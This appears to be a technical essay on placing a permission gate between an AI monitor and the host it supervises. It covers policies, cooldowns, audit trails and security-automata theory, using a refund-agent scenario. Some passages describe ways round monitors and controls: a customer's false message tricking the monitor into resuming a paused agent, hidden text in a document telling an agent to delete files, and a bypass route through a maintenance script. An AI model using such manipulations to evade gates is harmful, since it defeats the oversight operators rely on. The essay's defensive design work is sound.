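# Checking an AI monitor's interventions before they take effect: permission policies, cooldowns and audit trails

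## The monitor, the gate and the host

An AI monitor is a component that observes another system, the host, and proposes changes to it, called interventions, when something looks wrong. Interventions include pausing the host, correcting it or undoing a step. The host may be an AI agent (a program in which a language model chooses and takes actions in a loop), a web service or a machine. In the simplest arrangement, the monitor carries out its own interventions. A more cautious arrangement places a third component, the gate, between the monitor and the host, so that the monitor can only submit proposals. Each proposal is a structured request for one intervention on one target, with its parameters and reasons. The gate permits each proposal, denies it or refers it to a person before anything reaches the host.

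The gate applies a permission policy, a set of rules on which interventions the monitor may make, on which targets, with which parameters and under which conditions. Under default deny, the gate refuses whatever the policy does not expressly permit. Most gates also limit repetition. A cooldown is the minimum time that must pass before the same kind of intervention may happen again. It is meant to prevent thrashing, in which repeated or mutually reversing interventions keep the host from settling. Hysteresis addresses the same problem with two thresholds, a higher one for starting an intervention and a lower one for ending it, so that small fluctuations do not both start and end it. The gate keeps an audit trail of proposals, decisions, reasons and later outcomes. A trail with a fixed capacity is a bounded record, which must discard or summarise old entries to make room for new ones.

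Suppose a retailer runs an AI customer-service agent that answers messages and issues refunds. A monitor reads the agent's messages and its calls to the payment system, and proposes one intervention every 30 seconds: remind the agent of a rule, pause it, resume it, undo its last step, or stop it for good. Pause and resume each have a 60-second cooldown; the other interventions have none. The record holds 1,000 entries, one per proposal, so it covers eight hours and twenty minutes. A real monitor would make no proposals most of the time, but a steady rate keeps the arithmetic simple.

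### From observation to outcome

At ten o'clock the monitor's latest reading contains three refunds to one customer within four minutes. The monitor submits a proposal to pause the agent, which includes the refunds as the reason and the time of the reading. The gate checks that the policy lists pausing as a permitted action for this agent, that the last pause was more than 60 seconds ago and that the reading is recent (designs differ in the order of these checks). It permits the proposal and releases the command. The agent halts, and the gate records the proposal, the decision and the reason.

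The outcome, meaning the measured state of the host after the decision, is still missing. The agent platform may confirm within a second that the pause command ran, but a refund already on its way to the bank can still go through, and only a later check of the payment system will show that it did.

*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) implements this sequence for Kubernetes, software that runs services across a cluster of machines. Its planner, either a set of fixed rules or a language model, reads measurements from the cluster and proposes a single action in a fixed format. The format includes the target, the preconditions, the expected effect, a confidence value, a limit on how much may change, an observation period and a condition for reversing the action. The planner can propose only four actions: add one copy of a service, adjust its processor allowance slightly, evict one running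 copy, or return to an earlier software version. Only ordinary deterministic code may change the cluster. This code checks the proposal against fixed policy, checks it again against the cluster's current state just before execution, saves the previous state if the action is reversible, and changes only the declared target.

The design is careful, but it does not fully check outcomes. After adding a copy or changing the processor allowance, the controller monitors whether the copies stay ready to serve and restores the saved state if they do not. After the other two actions, eviction and version rollback, the published algorithm records success without this check. The check also tests only readiness, although the problem that prompted the intervention was slow responses to users. Interventions on a refund agent would be even harder to judge, because no standard signal shows that a conversation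 is healthy again.

### Two older versions of the same division

Psychologists distinguished monitoring from control well before anyone applied the distinction to AI agents. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided human cognition into an object-level, which does the remembering and learning, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object-level. In monitoring, information flows up to the meta-level and changes the model, while in control it flows down to the object-level and starts, continues or ends an action. What they call control is an intervention in the terms used above. The object-level has no model of the meta-level.

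Nelson and Narens argued that control by itself yields no information about the object-level, so a system that controls anything needs a monitoring component that is logically independent of the controlling one. In the case of the refund agent, sending the pause command doesn't tell the sender what happened next. Nelson and Narens also sketched a mechanism that monitors without controlling, which they compared to a spy, or to a time traveller who may not affect history. A gate puts the monitor most of the way to that position, but the monitor can still request interventions.

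In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) apply the two-level scheme to agents built on language models. They find that current agent frameworks usually lack a layer that monitors and regulates the whole run. They add that models may have usable signals about their own reliability and still fail to act on them, which is one argument for having a separate component monitor and regulate the run.

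The engineering version comes from research on self-adaptive software, programs that adjust themselves while running. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard structure. A managed system serves the users, and a managing system runs a feedback loop over it. The loop is usually called MAPE-K, after its four functions (monitoring, analysing, planning and executing) and the knowledge they share. In *ActivFORMS* (2019), the managing system senses through a probe and acts through an effector. The managed system is the host, but the managing system is more than a monitor because it also plans and executes changes. A gate separates planning from executing, so that the planner no longer controls the effector.

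*State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) surveys how self-adaptive systems choose between adaptations. It reports that most approaches weigh only the expected benefit of a change, several also count its cost, and risk has had very little attention. A loop that picks the option with the best expected benefit has no step for handling a wrong estimate, which is some reason to check its choice separately before it takes effect.

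Johnson, Tucker and Wang (2018), in *Monitoring and Intervention*, put the missing step in plain view, although they were after something else, a general theory of monitoring with the electronic tagging of offenders as its case study. In their formalism monitoring produces records and nothing more. A record is a tuple (e, χ, P, j): an entity e with characteristics χ, an attribute P of its behaviour, and a judgement j on whether or how far the attribute is present. A trigger tc converts the judgement into true or false, and an action act converts the old characteristics into new ones. The intervention rule is then:

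χ′ = act(χ) if tc(j) is true; otherwise χ′ = χ.

Whether the action follows depends only on the judgement, not on how old the judgement is or how many times the rule has already fired. A gate adds a second condition: χ′ = act(χ) only if tc(j) is true and g(p, s, h) = permit. Most of the design work is in defining g, which takes the proposal p, the host's current state s as far as the gate can measure it, and the history h of earlier decisions.

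### How a monitor goes wrong

The most obvious failure is a wrong reading by the monitor. Nelson and Narens warned that monitoring can miss things that are present and add things that are not, and they proposed treating introspection as an optician treats a telescope, as an instrument with distortions to measure. They cite an earlier experiment by Nelson and Leonesio, in which people studied each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, then recalled only 49 percent. That figure doesn't transfer to refund software, because participants had only one study period per item and human memory is very different from software. But the mechanism does transfer, since a wrong reading ended the studying too early and nothing checked the reading before the decision. Nelson and Narens also suggest that people may judge what they have learned by what is still in short-term memory, when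 a later test will draw on long-term memory. A monitor that reads only the refund agent's chat, while the money moves in the payment system, has much the same problem.

Simple triggers easily raise false alarms. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) describes a second agent that hands a task to a person when the first agent repeats a call (three identical calls, for example), when the task looks too complex, or when a step takes unusually long. All of these can happen in a healthy run. An agent working correctly might ask a slow bank three times whether a payment has cleared. Xu reports a success rate of 83.56 percent with the monitor and 75.78 percent without it. But the monitored agent made only 3 handoffs in 517 runs, one of which ended in success, so handoffs cannot account for its 39 fewer failures. The average monitored run also lasted about a tenth of a millisecond, too short for a call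 to a language model, so the trial probably did not involve live agents. The trial offers no usable estimate of how often such triggers misfire.

A reading can also be accurate when it is taken but out of date by the time it is used. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) gives an example from mobile networks. A planner detects low traffic in one cell, the area that a base station serves, and proposes to put the cell to sleep. By the time the proposal reaches the executor, the component that would carry it out, traffic may have shifted, a neighbouring cell may be nearly full, and another planner may have changed the priorities on the same resources. The executor therefore computes the gap between the planner's snapshot and current conditions before it acts. The refund agent can face a worse version of this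 problem. Suppose the monitor detects a wrong refund and proposes to undo the last step. If the agent has meanwhile detected the error and cancelled the refund itself, the last step is now the cancellation, and undoing it restores the wrong refund.

A customer could also manipulate the monitor, since it reads text that customers write. For example, someone who wants a paused agent working again could write text intended to make the monitor propose resuming it. The gate limits the damage because even a fully manipulated monitor can request only the five listed interventions, but resuming is one of them.

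The last failure can occur even when every reading is correct, because interventions take time to work. Mahdavi Hezavehi describes earlier research that treats the delay between triggering an adaptation and observing its effect as a drawback in itself. Suppose a reminder changes the refund agent's behaviour only when the agent finishes its current conversation, 90 seconds later. In the meantime, the monitor makes two more proposals based on behaviour it has already tried to correct. A pause can be worse, because a monitor that uses Xu's duration trigger counts the delay caused by its own pause as new evidence of trouble. Habibi and Leon-Garcia require their system to avoid oscillation and remediation loops, and their controller suppresses a second plan of the same type for the same target while the first is still in progress.

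A gate can catch some of these failures more easily than others. It can compare a timestamp with a clock and count recent pauses. A false alarm that is confident, fresh and well-formed is harder to catch, because the gate often has no information about the host beyond what the monitor supplies.

### A gate on the monitor or a gate on the host

Much of the research on gates for AI agents places the gate on the host's own actions rather than on the monitor's interventions. In the retailer's case, the gate would sit between the agent and the payment system and decide whether each refund may go through. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) uses this placement. The agent cannot call a target directly, and a connector that holds the credentials must obtain a current allowance before every consequential call. Each request can be allowed, held, escalated or denied. *Formal Policy Enforcement for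 Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a gate that blocks an outgoing email because of where its contents came from. *guardscope* (2026) sorts earlier work on runtime controls into observing behaviour, checking tool traffic, screening content, restricting access and evaluating enforcement. None of these categories is about limits on what a monitor may do to an agent. Some designs combine the two placements. The governance layer in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) decides whether a robot's proposed actions may proceed and also handles interruptions and rollbacks.

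Standards work on interventions has barely begun. Wu (2026) notes that no standard protocols exist for suspending an agent's task or returning it to a safe state when someone suspects a violation. The paper, *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks*, is an individual draft submitted to the internet's main standards body.

Results for a gate on the host's actions apply only partly to a gate on the monitor's interventions, and vice versa, mainly because a refusal has different effects. Refusing a refund leaves the money where it is, but refusing a pause lets the agent keep issuing refunds. Default deny is therefore cautious for the host's actions but risky for the monitor's interventions, especially stopping the agent.

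According to *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a gate on an agent's actions can prevent a violation only if every effect passes through it, decisions and effects happen in a single order, and the operation waits for the gate's decision. A gate on a monitor can also make a proposed intervention wait, but the host keeps running in the meantime, so the state that justified the intervention may be gone by the time the gate approves it.

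The same paper's rule for record-keeping transfers better. Under that rule, a refused request is recorded in the audit trace and not among the completed effects, and a refused pause should be recorded the same way.

### Three questions for the evidence

The gate should stop bad interventions, which for the retailer include a pause on a false alarm, an undo that reverses a correction, and a resume that a customer engineered. It should also let good interventions through in time. A gate that denied everything would stop every bad intervention but leave the agent unsupervised, and a pause that arrives after a minute of deliberation may arrive after the last fraudulent refund. People should also be able to find the gate's errors afterwards, including wrong refusals as well as wrong permissions. A wrong permission usually leaves a trace on the host, but a wrong refusal may leave none outside the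 record. If the gate wrongly refuses a pause at ten in the evening, the record's entry will be gone by half past six the next morning.

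## How a gate decides on a proposal

A gate runs a fixed series of checks between receiving a proposal and releasing a command to the host. The pseudocode combines overlapping procedures that engineers have written for network devices, robots and software agents. "Deny" and "refer" each end the run and record the reason in the audit trail.

```
allowed = (registry ∩ allow list) − block list

for each proposal:
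  1  parse it into fields                      unreadable → refer
  2  is the intervention in allowed?           no → deny
  3  target permitted, parameters in range,
     no policy rule against it?                no → deny
  4  read the host's state again:
     do the preconditions still hold?          no → deny
  5  cooldown over, and budget left?           no → deny
  6  risk at or below the ceiling?             no → refer
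  7  write the decision, save the old state    fails → deny
  8  execute
  9  measure the host, write the outcome       no better → roll back
```

The registry is the developer's list of every intervention the gate can carry out. The allow list is the operator's selection from it, and the block list names interventions that are forbidden even if they are on the other lists. The registry also sets the risk level of each intervention, so a monitor cannot lower that level by describing its proposal as harmless. If a person approves a referred proposal, it goes back to step 4, because the host may have changed while the person was deciding.

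### Why the steps come in this order

The gate parses each proposal first because every later check needs named fields. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, lists rejecting anything that fails to parse by default as one defence. For a monitor's proposals, referring them to staff seems better, since a garbled proposal may still be a real alarm. However, anyone who can make the monitor write nonsense, including a customer, can then fill the staff's queue.

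Checking each proposal against a fixed list keeps free-form commands from reaching the host. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) expresses this idea as a tuple (A, T, P, σ): a finite set A of action types, a type system T for their parameters, a set P of policy predicates, and a function σ that takes an action, its parameters and the context and returns allow or deny. The language model picks an action from A and never writes a raw command to a privileged tool. For the retailer, A contains the monitor's five interventions.

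A policy can forbid some proposals outright and leave others to a person. The rule catalogue in *ActGov* (2026), a system for checking the actions of AI agents, separates these two cases. Proposals that violate a hard invariant, such as a deletion the task did not call for, are denied. Procedural obligations instead trigger a request for approval, as with certain chat messages that contain web links. This separation prevents a tired reviewer from approving something the policy forbids.

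The policy check in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* can modify a request as well as allow, deny or escalate it. For example, it can let a robot arm proceed with less force and at a lower speed, which leaves the grasp itself unchanged. But if the monitor proposes undoing twenty steps and the gate undoes only one, that is a different intervention from the one the monitor judged necessary. The retailer's gate should therefore deny the proposal rather than shorten it, and let the monitor try again.

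Step 4 catches proposals that were right when the monitor made them but are now out of date. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer's applications, keeps this check even for reversible actions, because there may be no later component that could reverse a mistake. The paper also argues that a check before each action largely replaces a check afterwards, since a failed action shows up one step later, when the next action's precondition isn't met. That works for a scripted sequence, but the retailer's monitor may have nothing more to propose after a pause, so Step 9 has to check whether the pause worked.

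The cooldown in step 5 limits one kind of intervention, and the budget limits all kinds together. A monitor that rotated through reminding, pausing, undoing and resuming could respect every cooldown and still never leave the host alone. The *SoK* checklist includes limits on both action rates and cumulative cost, over short bursts and over longer rolling periods. (Designs differ on whether a cooldown starts with the command or with its effect.)

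The gate refers proposals to a person late in its checks, so that people see only those that every rule would let through. According to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026), an AI agent in Google's office software needs the user's confirmation before it sends an email, changes who can see a file or makes bulk edits, and Google's cloud customers can require human approval before an agent modifies production infrastructure.

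The gate records its decision in the audit trail before it carries out the intervention. If it crashes between the two steps, the trail contains an entry for an intervention that may not have happened, which is easier to sort out than an intervention that happened and left no entry.

The order of the checks matters little as long as they only read. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses small deterministic gates, each a function of the tool's name, its arguments and the state of a database. They run in sequence, and the first rejection blocks the call. Because these functions write nothing, rearranging them changes only the reason the agent receives, not which calls get through, provided they all read the same state. Order begins to matter when a check takes time, uses something up or involves a person. A gate that read the host's state first and then waited ten minutes for approval would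 act on old information. A gate that deducted from the budget before testing the parameters would let malformed proposals use it up.

### The Smith and Pai draft

*Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Pai, 2026) applies most of these steps to routers and switches. A language model diagnoses faults and proposes repairs but cannot act on the device directly. Separate software collects measurements, detects anomalies, checks the model's proposals and carries out the ones that pass. The language model and the anomaly detector together are the monitor, and the software that checks proposals is the gate. The draft's design therefore applies to the retailer more directly than a gate on an agent's own tool calls does.

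It carries little authority, however. Smith and Pai, of the network company Arrcus, submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as an individual Internet-Draft, which is a work in progress without IETF consensus. Version 00, from March 2026, was set to expire on 25 September 2026, and no newer version seems to have followed. Smith and Pai say they drew on experience with such systems in production networks, but they give no measurements.

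Under the draft, an intervention is available only if it appears in both the developer's registry and the operator's allow list, and the block list overrides both. The block list is not strictly necessary, because an operator can forbid an intervention by leaving it off the allow list, but it probably guards against later mistakes, such as a colleague copying another device's allow list onto this one. Developers fix the registry before deployment, and the gate discards any proposal outside it, so the language model cannot add a new kind of intervention.

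No intervention may touch the interfaces staff use to manage the device, the loopback interfaces that often serve as its identifier, or any other targets the operator adds to the list. Each intervention may touch only one named target, never "all peers". Parameter values must also stay within set ranges. For example, a routing cost may be from 1 to 65,534, but 65,535 should require a person's approval because the routing protocol gives it a special meaning.

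The draft also bars sequences in which a later step depends on the result of an earlier one, such as draining traffic from an interface, changing the interface and restoring the traffic. The retailer's sequence of pause, undo and resume is similar. A gate that checks each proposal separately would not detect it, since the monitor could submit the three steps half a minute apart and each would look complete. To enforce the ban, the gate would have to check proposals against the recent history.

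Risk has three levels. Low means no lasting effect, medium means a temporary disruption from which the device can recover, and high means a significant disruption or a permanent change. The default ceiling is medium, and anything above it waits for a person. An intervention that the gate cannot roll back also requires that the anomaly behind it be critical. The gate allows no interventions while the network is rearranging its own routes. Under the draft's rule, two or more critical routing anomalies in the same round of measurements indicate that this is happening.

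The default budget is five interventions an hour across all targets and three per target in 24 hours, with at most one irreversible intervention per target in that period. Operators can raise these limits to 20, five and two respectively. The gate counts interventions from timestamps in the audit trail, so restarting the software does not reset the count. These limits suit equipment that needs occasional repair, but the retailer's monitor has a single target and, at one proposal every 30 seconds, could use up its three daily interventions within a minute.

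Before each intervention, the software saves the target's current state. If it cannot, it does not intervene. Afterwards it takes new measurements and runs the anomaly detection again, ignoring any timer that would hide a repeated alarm. If the target has not improved, the software restores the saved state and calls a person. Smith and Pai do not settle whether a rollback counts against the budget. They define a remediation action as any change the software makes in response to an anomaly, which on a literal reading includes rollbacks. An implementation that follows this reading could use the last of its budget on a bad change and then be unable to reverse it, so rollbacks need an explicit exemption.

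All interventions stop when the audit trail cannot accept writes, the language model is unreachable, or no notification can reach a person. Operating without a working audit trail is one of the prohibitions that even the operator may not lift. A check that ends in an error counts as a refusal. By default, interventions are disabled and dry-run mode is on, so an operator must change both settings before the software can intervene.

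In *Reason Less, Verify More*, by contrast, a gate that crashes lets the original call proceed, so that bugs in the gate don't block good calls. Smith and Pai justify the opposite choice on the premise that a missed repair usually does less harm than a wrong one. This may well be true on a network, where a person will respond and the routing protocols repair some faults without help. It is doubtful for the retailer, because a full disk would disable the pause along with the undo, and the agent would go on issuing refunds. The retailer could keep the strict rule for undo and resume, but log pauses to a second, local file when the main trail is down.

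### Eight proposals from the retailer's monitor

Suppose the retailer's policy allows the five interventions on this one agent. An undo must specify the step it reverses, which must be the most recent one. The budget is 20 permitted interventions an hour. The risk ceiling is medium, and only the permanent stop is rated high. The monitor submits a proposal every 30 seconds, starting at 14:00:00. At 14:00:15, between the first and second proposals, an employee restarts the agent by hand.

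| Time | Proposal | Deciding check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Pause, after three refunds to one customer in four minutes | All passed | Permit |
| 14:00:30 | Pause again, for the same reason | Cooldown: 30 of 60 seconds left | Deny |
| 14:01:00 | Freeze the customer's account | Not on the list of interventions | Deny |
| 14:01:30 | Undo the last 20 steps | Parameter: only one step allowed | Deny |
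| 14:02:00 | Undo step 418, a wrong refund | Precondition: the last step is now 419, which cancelled that refund | Deny |
| 14:02:30 | Pause, after another refund to the same customer | All passed | Permit |
| 14:03:00 | Resume, after a message that a supervisor has cleared the customer | All passed | Permit |
| 14:03:30 | Stop for good | Risk above the ceiling | Refer |

The gate can refuse the account freeze or the undo of 20 steps without any information about the host, but it has to read the agent's latest steps to refuse the undo at 14:02:00.

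The refusal at 14:00:30 was right if the member of staff had checked the refunds before restarting the agent, because the cooldown then prevented an unnecessary intervention. Otherwise, the cooldown gave the agent two more minutes to pay out money.

The resume at 14:03:00 is a plain mistake, because the customer wrote the message about the supervisor and it was false. But the agent was paused, no cooldown was running and resuming is a permitted intervention, so the proposal met every condition.

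Smith and Pai's default limits would have changed the result in the last row. The two pauses and the resume already count as three interventions on one target, so the stop would exceed the daily limit before anyone considered its risk.

### Fixed rules or a language model as judge

A fixed rule cannot easily tell whether a customer's message is true. A language model can at least read the message and weigh it against the rest of the conversation. Google's semantic governance policies, in preview in November 2026, use a language model in this way to check the tool calls that an AI agent's model proposes. The policies apply to the host's own actions, but the choice between fixed rules and a language model judge is much the same for a monitor's interventions.

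According to Google Cloud, an administrator writes constraints in plain English, such as a ban on automatic refunds above $75. When the agent's model proposes a tool call, a gateway intercepts the response and sends the call, the constraints and the chat history to a policy engine. A language model in the engine checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and obeys the constraints. Both checks must pass. The engine returns ALLOW or DENY with a written reason, and a denial message replaces a refused call. The engine cannot refer a call to a person, and other products handle rate limits.

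Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes an example from Google in which a finance team's agent has a single policy, that unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses. The engine allows an email to the controller but blocks one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a planning document in which hidden text tells it to delete a folder of drafts. The engine denies the deletion because the user never asked for it. A list of permissions would have allowed it, since the agent may delete drafts and only the conversation shows that nobody wanted it to.

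A monitor proposes interventions without anyone asking for a particular one, so the gate has no obvious equivalent of the check against the user's request. It would have to decide using the constraints alone.

Google warns that the engine's verdicts come from a probabilistic model and may vary, so it advises customers to review them in a dry-run mode, which records verdicts without blocking anything, before enforcing them. The engine does not evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece. The judge bases its verdicts on the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, so any fact a policy depends on, such as the date of an earnings release, has to be in the agent's instructions.

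For the retailer, the most serious of these is the judge's dependence on the conversation. One example in Google Cloud's advice on writing constraints forbids marketing campaigns without a manager's approval. When the user writes that a named vice-president has approved a $50,000 budget, the judge allows the campaign because the conversation now documents an approval. That may be tolerable in an office, where the user is presumably an employee who would have to answer for a lie, but the retailer's users are customers. A judge that applied the same standard would accept the false message about the supervisor, allow the resume and log a well-written reason for it. A fixed rule could instead require an approval entry in the staff system, where customers cannot write.

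The same advice recommends hard numbers, because a language model handles a $50 limit better than words such as "reasonable" or "expensive". But ordinary code should compare the amount with $50, because it gives the same answer every time. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a Google demonstration, closely resembling the retailer's case, in which a customer with a $149 order tells a support agent to refund $10,000. Google assumes that a customer may trick the agent's model, and puts deterministic checks in ordinary code outside it, including transaction limits that can block the payment. A language model that judges proposals from the same conversation is exposed to some of the same tricks.

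Varying verdicts are a particular problem when a monitor repeats itself. Suppose a judge wrongly permits a certain bad proposal with probability q each time, independently of its other verdicts. The chance of at least one permission in n attempts is then

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 2 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, and a proposal arrives every 30 seconds, the chance reaches 91 percent within an hour. Errors on nearly identical inputs probably occur together, so the true figure would be lower. Still, a gate should not repeatedly send the same proposal to a judge. A rule from Smith and Pai helps prevent this by barring the software from retrying an intervention after a referral until a person re-enables it or the anomaly clears and returns.

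A judge also uses tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, on every call. The sample log entry in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* shows 1,859 tokens for allowing a single refund. At the retailer's rate of 2,880 proposals a day, that would be about 5.4 million tokens a day. The constraint in the sample concerns the length of an order number, which one line of code could check. The same page also sets the gateway to block calls when the policy engine fails, as Smith and Pai do.

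Some designs divide the work between code and a model. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a language model converts a written policy in advance into yes/no questions, rules for combining the answers, and code that computes facts from tool results. At run time, a judge answers the questions with probabilities, so a check can act only on confident answers. A rejected proposal goes back to the agent with temporary feedback, and the number of revisions is capped. For a monitor's proposals, a probability near 50% would be a sensible reason to ask a person to review the proposal. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a rule-based fast path combined with a model-based review of the commands and scripts that its Gemini assistant wants to run.

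If the rules run first and the judge can only add refusals, the judge never expands what the monitor may do. Its errors are then wrongly refused interventions, and refusing a pause does the most harm. The retailer would probably do best to use the judge for resume and undo, where the conversation matters most, and leave the pause to fixed rules.

### Whether an emergency stop should skip the cooldown and the approval

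The stop proposed at 14:03:30 went to a person for approval, and the agent was running in the meantime because of the mistaken resume. It had been issuing three refunds every four minutes, or one every 80 seconds. At that rate, another seven refunds go out if the person takes ten minutes to answer.

This kind of delay is the main argument for letting an emergency stop skip both the approval step and the cooldown. The argument against is that a stop is the monitor's strongest intervention. If stops were exempt, a single false alarm, or a single customer who had worked out what triggers the monitor, could shut down the retailer's customer service.

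Smith and Pai set different rules for human operators and for the software. A human operator may revoke the software's authority at any moment, and the software may not delay the revocation, require confirmation or impose conditions. Even when urgent, the software's own interventions must stay within the hourly and daily limits, and high-risk ones must wait for approval.

The emergency stop in the draft shuts down the software that watches and repairs the router, but leaves the host, the router itself, running. The equivalent for the retailer would be switching off the monitor, which would do nothing about the refunds. The draft therefore supports giving people a fast way to stop automation, but it is only weak support for exempting a monitor that proposes to stop its host.

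People should be able to stop the host without going through the gate, because they may need to do so when the gate has failed. Google's cloud has something similar. Revoking an agent's identity or access grant immediately ends the access that came with it, according to Google's account in Help Net Security.

Stopping is unsafe for some hosts, whoever orders it. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* includes a mode in which a person can pause or stop a robot at any time. But in discussing earlier work on robot rules, it warns that robots can freeze in the middle of a task, and that physical tasks often cannot pause safely unless the system preserves their state. Smith and Pai forbid shutting down all of a device's interfaces at once, even on an operator's order. For hosts like these, designers have to define a safe resting state before they can specify what an emergency stop should do. The refund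 agent is simpler, because halting it does little more than leave some conversations unfinished.

The exemption from the cooldown is the easier of the two to defend. Stopping an agent that has already stopped changes nothing, so a cooldown on stopping prevents very little. It can also do harm if the first command failed, because the monitor needs to be able to retry at once when the measurement in step 9 shows that refunds are still going out.

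*Harnessing Embodied Agents* describes a workable compromise for the approval step. When someone walks into the zone of a robot that fetches objects, the system pauses the robot, hands the decision to a human supervisor and resumes after clearance. The retailer's gate could handle a proposal to stop the agent permanently in the same way, by pausing the agent immediately and asking a person to approve only the permanent stop. No new refunds start while the person decides, and a false alarm makes some customers wait ten minutes for an answer. This pause would have to be exempt from the ordinary pause cooldown, because a monitor that proposes a stop has often proposed a pause shortly before.

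Even an exempt pause should pass the checks that take no time, such as whether the proposed target exists and is the right one, and it should leave an entry in the audit trail. A retailer with a hundred agents under one monitor would also want to cap how many the monitor can pause without approval. If the monitor misreads the payment system, it is likely to be wrong about all hundred at once.

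## What a permission check can and cannot guarantee

At 14:03:00 the retailer's gate let a customer's false message restart the refund agent, although every check ran as its designers intended. A better rule would have blocked the restart. No rule can prevent some other failures, and computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely which ones, mostly in work on operating systems.

### Conditions on the gate itself

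*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) advised the US Air Force on shared computers whose users held different security clearances. Anderson assumed that one of those users was malicious and could run any program. He proposed a reference monitor, which checks each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. In this report's terms, it is a gate rather than a monitor. Anderson required that the mechanism run on every attempt, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

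The retailer's gate won't check every intervention if there is a second route to the agent. For example, if a maintenance script updates the agent each night and then resumes it, a monitor that can trigger the script can restart a paused agent without submitting a proposal, bypassing the gate's rules. Anderson allows some programs to be exempt from the check but counts them as part of the security mechanism, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. Only measurement can show whether a deployed gate covers every route.

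Someone can tamper with the gate without touching its code, by changing the data it reads. For example, if the gate reads supervisors' approvals from the database table where the refund agent logs its conversations, a customer can forge an approval by getting the agent to write the right line. The allow list, the risk levels and the time of the last pause also need protection from tampering.

Anderson used the HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III, to show why the size of a checking mechanism matters. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but programs depended on the operating system for input and output, and most of that system ran with the confinement switched off, so the check did not always run. Even if the operating system is counted as part of the checking mechanism, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse completely. A gate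 that relies on a language model as its judge is even harder to verify, because nobody can analyse a large language model completely. If a small piece of ordinary code has to approve every intervention and the judge can only add refusals, analysing that code is enough to establish what the gate will never permit.

Attacking the gate as a test cannot establish that it is secure. Anderson pointed out that a team of testers can reveal flaws, but if they find none, the system's security remains unknown. At the time, every known team had managed to break in. The study also assumed that the system identifies its users reliably, that the communication lines are secure and that the hardware works. The retailer's gate similarly needs a way to confirm that proposals come from the monitor and approvals from staff.

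### Rules that a gate can enforce by refusing

Even a gate that meets Anderson's conditions can enforce only certain rules. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies mechanisms that observe a program's steps and halt the program when its next step would break a rule. In the retailer's case, the program is the monitor and its steps are the interventions it proposes. The gate refuses a single proposal and waits for the next one instead of halting the monitor. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) describes this permit-or-deny arrangement as a variant of the same model, so Schneider's result should carry over.

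The mechanism observes only one run of the program, so it cannot enforce a rule that compares runs. For example, it cannot enforce "The monitor's pauses must not depend on the customer's nationality", because that would require knowing what the monitor would have proposed for a different customer. The mechanism also cannot look ahead, so it must refuse a step that breaks the rule even if a later step would have corrected the violation. If a run breaks the rule, the mechanism must refuse it after finitely many steps.

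Schneider showed that every rule within these limits is a safety property, meaning that it says some bad thing never happens. Formally, a set P of acceptable runs is a safety property if every run σ outside P has a step i such that

σ[..i] t ∉ P for every continuation t,

where σ[..i] stands for the first i steps of σ. Once the bad thing has happened, no continuation can repair it.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that a person eventually reviews every pause. The gate can never establish that this property has been violated, because the review may still come however long a pause has waited. In Schneider's example, a mechanism can forbid a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot guarantee delivery, because the seller may do nothing.

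Schneider writes enforceable rules as security automata. An automaton has a set of states, one or more starting states, and a list of transitions that gives the next state for each event. The mechanism refuses any step for which the current state has no transition. The rule "never resume before a person has reviewed the pause" needs two states. It begins in Clear, which means that no pause is waiting for a review:

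| State | Pause | Review of the latest pause | Resume | Restart by staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Go to Unreviewed | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Unreviewed | Stay | Go to Clear | **No transition: deny** | Go to Clear |

Each pause needs its own number, and a review should count only if it carries the number of the latest pause. Otherwise, a late review of a morning pause could release the agent from an afternoon pause.

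The pause at 14:02:30 puts this automaton in Unreviewed. That state has no transition for a resume, so the gate rejects the one at 14:03:00 whatever the customer wrote, provided that review events come only from the staff system. The table includes a column for restarts because an employee restarted the agent by hand at 14:00:15. Without that column, the automaton would have stayed in Unreviewed while the agent was running.

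The guarantee covers events as the automaton defines them, which may differ from what people mean by those events. One of Schneider's automata forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. He warns that the rule holds only if the "send" event includes every way of sending a message, and some of those ways are hard to find. Similarly, an employee of the retailer can click "reviewed" without reading anything.

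### What a gate gains by suppressing or inserting steps

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) asked what a mechanism could enforce if it could do more than allow a step or halt the program. Their edit automata can also suppress a step or insert one that the program never attempted, which helps enforce rules that a run may break for a while and then satisfy again.

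For example, the retailer might want every undo to be followed by a reminder of the rule the agent broke. An undo violates this requirement until the reminder follows. A gate that can only permit or refuse must decide on the undo before any reminder arrives. An edit automaton can hold the undo back, let the monitor continue as if it had gone through, and release both when the reminder arrives. Ligatti and colleagues compare the method to database transactions, which become visible only once they are complete.

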